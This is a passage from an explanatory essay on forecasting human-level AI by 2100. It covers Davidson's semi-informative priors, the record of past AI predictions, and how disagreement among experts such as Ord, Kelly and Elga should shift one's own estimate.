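Under Laplace's rule, the start date determines the answer. With a first-trial chance of 1 in 300, the start date changes the answer by only a few percentage points, and the result depends almost entirely on m. Another input, which Davidson calls the number of *virtual successes*, controls how much each failure counts. The formulas above use a value of 1. Setting it at 0.5, the lowest value he favours, makes each failure count double and lowers the 17% estimate to about 14%.

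### Which inventions AGI resembles

To choose m, Davidson looks at four *reference classes*, groups of past cases that AGI might belong to. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

| Reference class | AGI by 2100, from 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 7% | Most |
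| Technology that transforms work and society | At most 33% | Some |
| Other exciting technologies that scientists are working towards | At most 33% | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 25% | Least |

The first class gives a lower bound for the starting probability. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to give such a field less than a 5% chance of reaching its goal in 50 years, so m should be no more than about 1,000. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the main report, supports this with a list of past successes. In 1930 physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force, and 15 years later they had an atomic bomb. Chemists went from Lavoisier's first list of elements in 1789 to Mendeleev's periodic table in 1871. The advances on the list took 78 years on average, and if AGI were typical of them, m would be between 50 and 100.

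The list includes only technologies that succeeded, as Davidson admits. Practical fusion power isn't on it, though physicists were already pursuing it in the 1950s. Some of the end points are also arbitrary. One entry runs from the first solar panel in 1881 to 2017, when solar panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity, a share that no inventor in 1881 was aiming for. Davidson lowers the first-trial chance by a factor of three to account for the bias toward successes, and ends up with 1 in 300 as a "conservative but plausible" figure.

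He doesn't lower it further, partly because a field that keeps going for decades is probably pursuing something achievable. Persistence is some evidence of that, but alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold and failed.

The second class, developments that transformed work and society as thoroughly as AGI would, gives a ceiling. Davidson counts two, the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years would imply about a 1.5% chance of another between 2027 and 2100. But technology now advances far faster than it did for most of that period. Davidson assumes that a year with twice as much technological progress is twice as likely to bring a transformation, which raises the estimate for 1957 to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40. AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so its chance should be no higher. He settles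 on a limit of 1 in 100.

Most of that ceiling comes from the assumption about progress, which multiplies the yearly chance by about 50. The assumption is sensible, but two cases are too few to confirm it. The count of two is also debatable, and counting four transformations would double the estimates.

With the third class, we judge AGI by the same standard as other equally ambitious goals. Suppose twenty fields each have such a goal, and we give each a 1 in 100 chance of success every year because scientists are trying hard. We should then expect about one success every five years. If successes have been rarer than that in recent decades, 1 in 100 is too high. Davidson gives this argument little weight because it relies on several doubtful assumptions, including which goals count as comparable.

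Mathematical conjectures would be a good comparison if AGI depended on one deep insight, but Davidson doubts that it does. They are also a strange comparison now that AI systems are themselves settling conjectures.

Together, the four classes support a range for m of 100 to 1,000, with a best guess of 300. That range gives a 7% to 33% probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2100, and the best guess gives 18%. The supplement's conservative figure is the central one here because the other classes lower the estimate that the list of successes alone would give.

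Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Of those four ambitions, only flying to the moon has been achieved. We can't tell from history whether AGI is more like the moon landing or immortality, and Davidson says the choice of class is highly subjective.

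### More researchers and bigger computers

So far each year has counted as one trial, but a year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than one in which a few dozen do. Davidson adjusts for this by counting each increase of about 4% in the number of researchers, the typical annual growth of a research field, as one trial. He uses percentage growth rather than headcount because discoveries get harder to make as a field matures.

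According to his preferred source, AI research was growing by 11% a year, which works out to 2.75 trials a year. This has about the same effect as raising the first-trial chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 109, and it roughly doubles the probability of AGI by 2036, as estimated from 2020, from 4% to 8%.

Computing power grew even faster. An OpenAI analysis of image recognition suggested that 1% more researchers helped about as much as 5% more computation, so Davidson counts every 20% increase in computation as a trial. He also tries two versions with biological anchors like Cotra's, giving AGI an even chance of existing by the time a developer has used as much computation as a human lifetime in one version, or as evolution in the other. His central estimate from computation is a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

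The effect on the probability for 2100 is smaller, because nobody can reasonably extrapolate 11% growth for 80 years. Davidson assumes that the number of researchers grows at the normal rate after 2036 and that spending on computation levels off at $1 billion.

He then averages the approaches, which is the step Halpern objected to. The central estimate starts with 30% of the weight on calendar years, 30% on researchers, 30% on computation and 10% on AGI being impossible. Here is how the three final estimates differ:

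| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial chance per calendar year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Starting weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Growth in researchers until 2036 | 7% a year | 11% a year | 16% a year |
| Largest spending on computation by 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson set the weights by intuition, and published a tool so that readers could substitute their own.

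Davidson repeats throughout the report that his method leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, and that an overall judgement should take both into account. The 20% is therefore not his forecast, although people sometimes quote it as one. The woman in isolation would give the same answer whether machines could prove famous theorems or still lost at draughts, provided that the field had grown equally fast in both cases. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the AI of the day was so far from AGI, but now it probably makes them too low.

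### What the reviewers objected to

Halpern called the report the most serious attempt of its kind that he had seen, though he wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. Besides objecting to single probabilities, he worried that a coin with a constant bias is the wrong model if AGI requires a sequence of breakthroughs. If it needs three, for example, the chance of success is close to zero before the first and much higher after the second.

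The economist Robin Hanson complained in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) that the key assumptions are hard to find. He also objected that Davidson's model always makes the first year the most likely date for success, and each later year less likely than the one before. If the probability is really concentrated around some later period, the model will be most wrong about the years before it. Hanson would trust such a model for the median date, but not for the low percentiles that Davidson wanted from it. The objection applies to 2100 as well as to 2036, because a 20% chance by 2100 makes that year only the 20th percentile.

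The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected to the draft's estimate of 7.3% for 2036. They thought the decimal place was absurd when the question was so vague and the inputs so arbitrary, and they wanted a wider range. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the method, called the method "useless", arguing that nobody can say what the "first trial" was or give it a sensible probability.

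Davidson's main reply is that the coin is just one convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need, and that other ways give similar results if the forecaster chooses their inputs by the same reasoning. To test this, he built a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its yearly chance of success was much lower than the coin model's in the first years, but within a factor of two of it after a few decades. The two converge because neither contains any information about how many steps are left, so the woman in isolation can't rule out that only one remains.

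That answers Halpern and Hanson reasonably well, as long as we know no more than she does. Davidson concedes that he tried only a few alternatives and that the argument isn't conclusive. Even if he is right about the factor of two, an error that large would turn 20% into 10% or 40%. His reply also makes the estimate's justification depend entirely on the inputs, which Hájek and Strasser found arbitrary.

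The framework works better as a check on confident scepticism. Karnofsky used it this way in *Forecasting transformative AI*, when he asked how much evidence anyone should demand before believing that transformative AI is likely this century. He concluded that the burden of proof isn't enormous. A claim that starts at a probability of 20% needs far less evidence than a claim that a new startup will be the next Google.

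### How much the prior still matters

The table uses the odds form of Bayes' rule from earlier to show how far the same evidence moves three different priors. The factor in the first column is the probability of the evidence if human-level AI arrives by 2100, divided by its probability if it doesn't.

| Strength of the evidence | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
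| 2 times likelier | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 8 times likelier | 30% | 67% | 89% |
| 32 times likelier | 63% | 89% | 97% |

We can only estimate the factor, by asking what a reasonable person might have said in 2021 if told about the AI of late 2026, including its proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem and METR's finding that it was speeding up research at Anthropic. If human-level AI were coming by 2100, she might have given these developments only a 40% chance of happening so soon, since most of the possible arrival dates were still decades away. If it weren't coming by then, she might have said 5%. The factor is the ratio of these probabilities, 8, which raises a prior of 20% to 67% and a prior of 50% to 89%.

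Those invented figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. Aaronson and Belkin both said that people who expected a very long wait were surprised, which is one reason to think 5% isn't too low. Davidson's 20% already includes rapid growth in researchers and computing power, so a forecaster who starts there shouldn't count the bigger budgets again, only the results they produced.

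Davidson's later work shows how far inside-view evidence can move an estimate. *Monte Carlo analysis*, an online version of a model he built to simulate AI development, gives an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100 when run with his beliefs about the inputs. That is a harder milestone than the AGI of his earlier report. Reaching 89% from a starting probability of 20% would require evidence that multiplies the odds by about 32, or by about 8 from a starting probability of 50%. But the 89% depends on guesses about how much computation AGI requires, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an observation.

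The choice between starting at 20% and starting at 50% still matters, but less than it did. If the evidence multiplies the odds by 8, 20% rises to about 67% and 50% to about 89%, with the expert panel's 80% in between. Both starting points make human-level AI more likely than not as long as the factor is above 4. Someone who started at 20% and hasn't moved has to believe either that the progress of recent years was just as likely in a world without human-level AI by 2100 as in a world with it, or that people have become much more likely to stop the research. Someone who started at 5% could accept the progress as evidence with a factor of nearly 5 and still reach only 20%, but would have to defend starting at the bottom of Davidson's range.

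## How accurate past forecasts of AI have been

The expert panel's 80% is useful evidence only if people who forecast AI know something about when it will arrive. According to one popular account of their record, researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s and have always been wrong. A newer account is that nearly everybody keeps underestimating AI. Some facts support each account, but the first would lower an estimate for 2100 and the second would raise it.

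### Why expertise helps less here

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists the conditions under which experts judge well, based on decades of psychological research. The table applies some of these conditions to AI.

| Experts do well when | Forecasting human-level AI |
|---|---|
| They soon learn whether they were right | Most wait decades to find out |
| The task repeats | It arrives once |
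| The thing they are judging holds still | Methods, hardware and funding keep changing |
| They can break the problem into parts | Possible, but many forecasters don't try |
| People expect some errors | Yes |

Armstrong and Sotala thought only the last condition clearly favoured AI forecasters. Feedback matters most, and a researcher who predicted in 1995 that human-level AI would arrive in 2040 has had none on that forecast. Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make up for the lack of feedback. Grace and colleagues describe their survey respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skills.

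How well anyone can forecast AI also depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning lots of hard work and money, from insight. Companies can usually predict roughly when they will finish a video game, despite the creative work involved, because they have made games before. Nobody can predict in the same way when a new insight will come. Someone who expects AI as soon as computers match the brain's processing power is treating the problem as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala would accept that only with a good argument that no new insight is needed.

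Experts can improve their forecasts by deriving them from an explicit model. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a follow-up based on five case studies, found that models did better than expert judgement and that experts were generally overconfident. Muehlhauser cites a large review by Mullins of past technology forecasts, in which extrapolating measured trends was usually more accurate than asking experts.

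Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. The data did not support the joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The most damaging result was that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical forecasts, which suggested that expertise did not improve the forecasts.

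That result came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model. The futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore counted as an expert in one row and a non-expert in another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by group.

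| Who made the prediction | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So the groups differ, but this doesn't show which of them is right. AGI researchers may know more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* found only two substantial biases, this kind of self-selection and a tendency for early dates to be published more often. It judged AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative. Many of them can't be graded yet, since a 2012 prediction that AI was 20 years away points to 2032.

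### What the pioneers said

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the remark to 1965 and quote it as proof that the field has always overpromised. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that in the original text Simon expected people to keep many jobs, including face-to-face services and work in rough, changeable surroundings. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI.

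This defence is only half convincing. Simon didn't predict mass unemployment, because he was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where machines outperform them least, even if machines are better at every job. But he did say that machines would be able to do any work by about 1980, and they could not do so then.

The mathematician I. J. Good was also wrong. In 1962 he guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 his date for a machine far beyond any human was about 1994, give or take ten years, so his forecast had slipped by sixteen years in the space of eight. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

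The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter accused him of inventing quotations. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

Other researchers were more careful. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider cited an estimate that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military value before 1980. He added that people and computers might need to work together for 10 years or 500. In 1977, John McCarthy said AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take five to 500 years. Most early papers gave no date, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than enthusiasts to write one down.

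The 1972 poll is a better guide to ordinary opinion than any of these quotations. As Muehlhauser reports the results, 27% of the computer scientists expected adult human-level computing within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Nearly 60% were therefore wrong, since no such machine existed by 2022, although MIRI counts the poll as a good performance because the most common answer was right. Computer scientists as a group were too optimistic, but much less so than the most famous members of the profession.

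After about 1973, optimistic predictions became rare. The search used to build the database of predictions found only three dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about *expert systems*, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of them configured computer orders and saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year. Senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn younger colleagues against promising too much. The claim that experts have been predicting imminent human-level AI for seventy years therefore rests mostly on predictions by a few prominent people between 1956 and 1973.

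In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the day wouldn't lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected to find this critique weak, but after reading it he thought it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He isn't sure he would have listened in 1965 to a philosopher who was contradicting the leading computer scientists.

### Chess: first too early, then too late

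Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction.

By 1989 the error had reversed. David Levy asked participants in that year's World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human champion. MIRI reports that 13 of the 43 guessed years from 1992 to 1995, one correctly guessed 1997, 28 chose later years and one said never. The median answer was somewhere between 1998 and 2009, which was not a bad estimate. But 12 people were wrong by at least thirteen years about an event in their own field that was only eight years away. Kurzweil got almost exactly the right year by extrapolating from two decades of steady improvement in chess programs.

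A trend line could predict when computers would win at chess, but not what that would mean for the rest of AI. In 1976, I. J. Good mistakenly wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" ultra-intelligent machines. METR's time horizons have the same limitation today.

### The record since 2016

The researcher surveys asked about narrow milestones as well as HLMI, and AI has since reached some of them. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the forecasts for 32 of these milestones in 2023. The 2016 respondents did well. Six of their dates were too early and six too late, and only one milestone, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% interval. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and Alexander's judges thought it did so that year.

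In 2022 a mostly new group of respondents answered the same questions and did far worse. By the time Alexander graded them, nine milestones had been reached, all earlier than predicted. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT achieved five of these milestones, which respondents had predicted were four to ten years away. They also expected AI to win at top-level poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten champions in 2019.

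In 2023, this test could not yet show that any of the 2022 forecasts were too optimistic, because the earliest date in them was 2024. Even so, if the respondents had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have arrived that early. Eight did, though five of those came from a single product.

Alexander thinks respondents choose a number of years away that sounds reasonable, rather than a date. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. This resembles "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasts always put AI about thirty years away. Muehlhauser found a similar pattern in HLMI forecasts up to 2015, with the median date moving about a year later each year. The pattern broke in 2023, when the forecast date moved thirteen years earlier.

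Experienced forecasters aren't reliably better at predicting AI progress. Alexander cites an analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus, whose combined forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points on questions in general but by only 0.88 on AI questions. The AI questions may have been harder.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a cleaner comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions at the same time. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

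| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' outlook. That exaggerates the evidence, because the four results shared a cause, the rapid improvement of language models.

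The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underrate technology in general. In 2024 machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

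### Eighteen months of surprises

Todd has a longer list of recent misses. One of the largest is from a December 2024 survey, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize ones. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The 2054 date was odd in any case, because the 2023 survey had put HLMI, which should include mathematics, in 2047.

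Todd's other forecasts predicted faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

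Todd says his or her own forecasts were too slow because AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's numbers often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate the pace of progress, and only slightly. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

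Some forecasts have roughly matched or exceeded actual progress, though. At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals and half of them expecting HLMI by 2030, forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on a test of software repairs (88% against 80.9%) and too low on one of cybersecurity (62% against 82%). They badly underestimated the revenue of three leading companies, forecasting $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion.

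Some forecasts were much too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* records one person who gave a 60% chance that a model from OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and another who offered to bet up to $100,000 on a form of AGI by the end of that year. Neither happened. But forecasters mostly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

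The authors of *AI 2027* graded their own scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. By July they had raised this to about 75%. The pace converts a predicted wait into an actual one:

actual wait = predicted wait ÷ pace

The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI advance from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the advance would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to late 2028.

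Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% by averaging very different results by category. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on the software-repair test by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%, while OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. When they weighted each prediction equally instead, the mean was already 75% in February. They also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the later events further.

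### What short-run scores leave open

The people who predicted 2025 best disagree about the rest of the century. In Epoch AI's data, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy so far and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100.

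People can agree about benchmark scores while disagreeing about what the benchmarks measure. Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how much progress towards human-level machine intelligence a high score indicates. Another year of accurate benchmark forecasts from both of them wouldn't settle this disagreement.

Sarma and colleagues point to a further difficulty, which is that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure anyone's calibration. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to events of a certain kind, another gives 60%, and 80% is correct. The number of independent events it typically takes for the results to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1 is

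ln 20 ÷ [0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4)] ≈ 33

The closest long-range test of forecasts about human-level AI is the 1972 poll, which covers one event at a 50-year horizon. Nobody has a set of 33 resolved forecasts that looked 74 years ahead.

The tournament's next important date is 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and the AI specialists gave 9%. If he does, the odds favoring the specialists' outlook over the superforecasters' rise by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, they shift toward the superforecasters by only about 9% (99 to 91).

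Short-run scores can still test the reasons behind a long-range forecast. If someone put human-level AI after 2100 because she expected AI to need another thirty years to do original mathematics, that reason no longer holds. The same scores weaken a forecast much less if it rests on the difficulty of physical work, or of judgement without checkable answers.

### How much to correct for each record

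The table starts from the 2026 panel's median answers (20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100) and scales the time from the end of 2026 to each date up or down. The assumption is that probability rises evenly between those dates.

| Actual wait compared with the panel's | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Four times as long | About 30% |
| Twice as long | About 57% |
| The same | 80% |
| Half as long | At least 80% |

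Simon's chess forecast was off by a factor of four, but applying the same factor to the panel's forecast would be hard to justify. Simon was one enthusiast at the start of a field with almost no results to extrapolate from, while the panel has hundreds of members and decades of measured progress to draw on. The chess programmers of 1989 also had a record to draw on, and most of them expected progress to take longer than it did.

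The early failures justify giving a long wait for human-level AI a substantial probability. Simon, Good and Minsky saw machines do things that had seemed to require intelligence, and assumed that the rest would follow quickly. Someone who infers from AI's success in mathematics that human-level AI is only a few years away may be repeating their mistake. If a forecaster accepts the panel's figures but gives a one-in-four chance that its waits are half as long as they should be, her estimate for 2100 falls from 80% to about 74%.

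Recent underestimation justifies a larger correction, but mainly to forecasts for the next few years. Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue have missed many times, mostly by being too low, so someone forecasting next year's scores should stay close to the current trend rather than aim below it. The same correction has little effect on forecasts for 2100. Halving every predicted wait would move the panel's 40% chance of human-level AI from 2050 to 2038, but its 80% chance by 2100 could rise only by taking from the remaining 20%, part of which is the chance that human-level AI never arrives.

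Adjusting current forecasts for these past misses also risks correcting them twice. Todd adjusted for the faster trend at the end of 2025 and then forecast more accurately, and other forecasters have probably adjusted too. The panel gave its 80% in April and May 2026, when its members already knew about most of these misses, but not about the Navier–Stokes proof.

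## What disagreement among experts should do to one's own estimate

Whatever probability a forecaster gives for human-level AI by 2100, some well-informed people will think it is badly wrong. If she says 60%, Landgrebe and Smith will think it should be almost zero, while Lifland, who is 90% confident of an Automated Coder by 2070, will probably think it is too low. She can decide that they are mistaken, or she can treat their opinions as a sign that she might be. Philosophers have argued about this choice for about twenty years, mostly using examples about restaurant bills, horse races and the weather.

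### Splitting the difference

Suppose you and four friends split a restaurant bill equally. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, and one of your friends gets $45. You have both done this many times, and when your answers differed, each of you was right about half the time. Neither of you is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that you should consider the two answers about equally likely to be right.

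Your friend is an *epistemic peer*, meaning that, leaving this particular sum aside, you think she is as likely as you to be right when you disagree. Elga defends the same conclusion, which he calls the *equal weight view*. On this view, if you think rain is 55% likely and a forecaster with the same data and an equally good record says 45%, you should both move to the midpoint, about 50%.

Elga argues that favouring your own judgement over a peer's leads to an absurd result. Suppose you and a peer judge a long series of horse races, and whenever you disagree you are 70% confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70, and you would conclude that you were the better judge without either of you having learned who won.

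When two people agree on the facts but assign different probabilities, it is hard for either to act on their own estimate while calling the other's equally reasonable. Christensen imagines two doctors who agree on all the facts of a case. One gives 65% to the simpler diagnosis, while the other gives 65% to the one that fits the data slightly better. If the simpler diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment, the first doctor can't very well order it while admitting that her colleague's probabilities are just as reasonable as hers. She has to think that her colleague weighed the evidence wrongly, or else move towards her colleague's view. Many disputes about AI are like this, because people who accept the same benchmark scores give different weight to trends and to history.

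### Does the original evidence still count?

Justin (2025) says in *More Hope for Conciliationism* that the equal weight view has had a largely negative reception. One objection is that the view undermines itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes it, so anyone who does ought to become less confident of it. This is a problem for a universal principle, but it is not much of a reason to ignore the friend who got $45.

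Kelly raises a more serious objection to splitting the difference in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. Suppose the evidence for some claim supports a credence of 70%, which is what you have, but your peer misreads the same evidence and says 30%. If you both move to 50%, your answer depends only on the two opinions and no longer on the evidence itself. Kelly thinks you should weigh the original evidence along with both opinions, which would usually put you somewhere between 50% and 70%.

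Kelly once held that a person who read the evidence correctly could ignore someone who disagreed, but he gave this up. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one by one. Each independently tells her that it is unsound. Even though she is right, it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain.

Kelly holds that strong evidence, such as a proof, can outweigh one colleague's doubts, but that weak evidence counts for little against many independent opinions. Nobody has anything like a proof about whether human-level machine intelligence will arrive by 2100, so someone who follows Kelly should still change her estimate substantially when informed people disagree with her, as long as they reached their views independently. She also can't check that she is the one who read the evidence correctly, since people who misread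 it feel just as confident.

### Peers without a track record

In the restaurant example, you can recognise a peer because you both have a track record. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human-level AI, and the people who might count as peers have different strengths. A machine-learning researcher knows the methods, a superforecaster has done well on other questions, and an economist knows how slowly firms change.

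Elga argues that a forecaster who disagrees with someone should set aside her reasoning about the disputed question and ask which of them would probably be right. When the question is tied to many others, she often won't regard the other person as a peer, meaning someone as likely to be right as she is. Two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion probably also disagree about rights and souls, so each already thinks the other has poor judgement in this area. Similarly, someone who thinks benchmarks reveal little about real work will believe that Kokotajlo has misjudged many related questions, and he can think the same of her, so both can keep their estimates.

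That seems too convenient. Sherman (2015), in *Unconfirmed Peers and Spinelessness*, allows people to remain confident in some such cases, but only if they find justifiable reasons for thinking their opponents less credible. There are a few such reasons in the debate about AI. For example, a forecaster who was sure that machines would need decades to do original mathematics has been wrong about something relevant. Christensen's stricter default is that other people's disagreement should move you, even if you know little about them, unless you have reason to think that your evidence and judgement are unusually good.

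The exact ranking matters less than one might expect. Suppose a forecaster whose own estimate is 30% meets someone who says 80%. If she thinks they are equally likely to be right, she moves to 55%. If she thinks the other person is twice as likely to be right, she moves to 63%, and if half as likely, to 47%. To stay at 30%, she would have to think the other person's opinion is worthless.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

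Ord applies this reasoning to whole probability distributions. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, mainly because so many intelligent, well-informed people still disagree. Anyone who puts nearly all her probability on a few years must think that her peers hardly ever see things more clearly than she does, when they do half the time. Many of these peers also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can evaluate.

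Ord adds that many individual experts have broad distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions had the same general shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks averaging them is a reasonable approach. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI summarised that year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

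New evidence has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. On Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI fell over five years from about 50 years to about five. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast dates have moved later and Erdil's have moved earlier. Some of the remaining disagreement is a difference of emphasis. When one person warns that AI could transform the world in a few years and another answers that ten or twenty years is more likely, both claims are true under Ord's distribution.

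That distribution, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. It gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival in the next five years. To estimate what it implies for 2100, suppose that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve between the median, 12 years away, and the 90% point, 100 years away. The 90% point of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so 2100, which is 74 years away, is

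1.28 × ln(74 ÷ 12) ÷ ln(100 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.10

standard deviations above it. That gives a probability of about 86%.

A forecaster can accept everything Ord says about uncertainty and still be confident that human-level machine intelligence will arrive this century. Ord argues against naming a narrow range of years, and most of the years he is unsure about come before 2100. People who cite expert disagreement as a reason to say 50% for 2100 are confusing doubt about exactly when it will arrive with doubt about whether it will arrive this century.

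Ord's argument for a broad distribution is weaker when applied to the probability by 2100, because that probability depends on whose views go into the mixture. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil disagree about when AI will be able to do remote work, but none of them is known for doubting that it will happen this century. If a forecaster gives three quarters of the weight to Ord's distribution and a quarter to people who say 20%, her probability for 2100 falls from 86% to about 70%. Ord's argument doesn't determine how much weight those people should get.

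### Three hundred experts, or five

Kelly warns that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who had studied philosophy at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about truth, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it. If a student believes something because her teacher does, her belief is not additional evidence for it.

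AI forecasters influence one another in the same way. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual predictions in one collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He noticed that experts' dates agreed well with simple extrapolations of computing power, but he suspected that many of the experts already knew those extrapolations. Karnofsky's estimate of a two-thirds chance by 2100 also drew on the work of Cotra and Davidson, so anyone who treats all three as separate opinions counts Cotra's and Davidson's twice.

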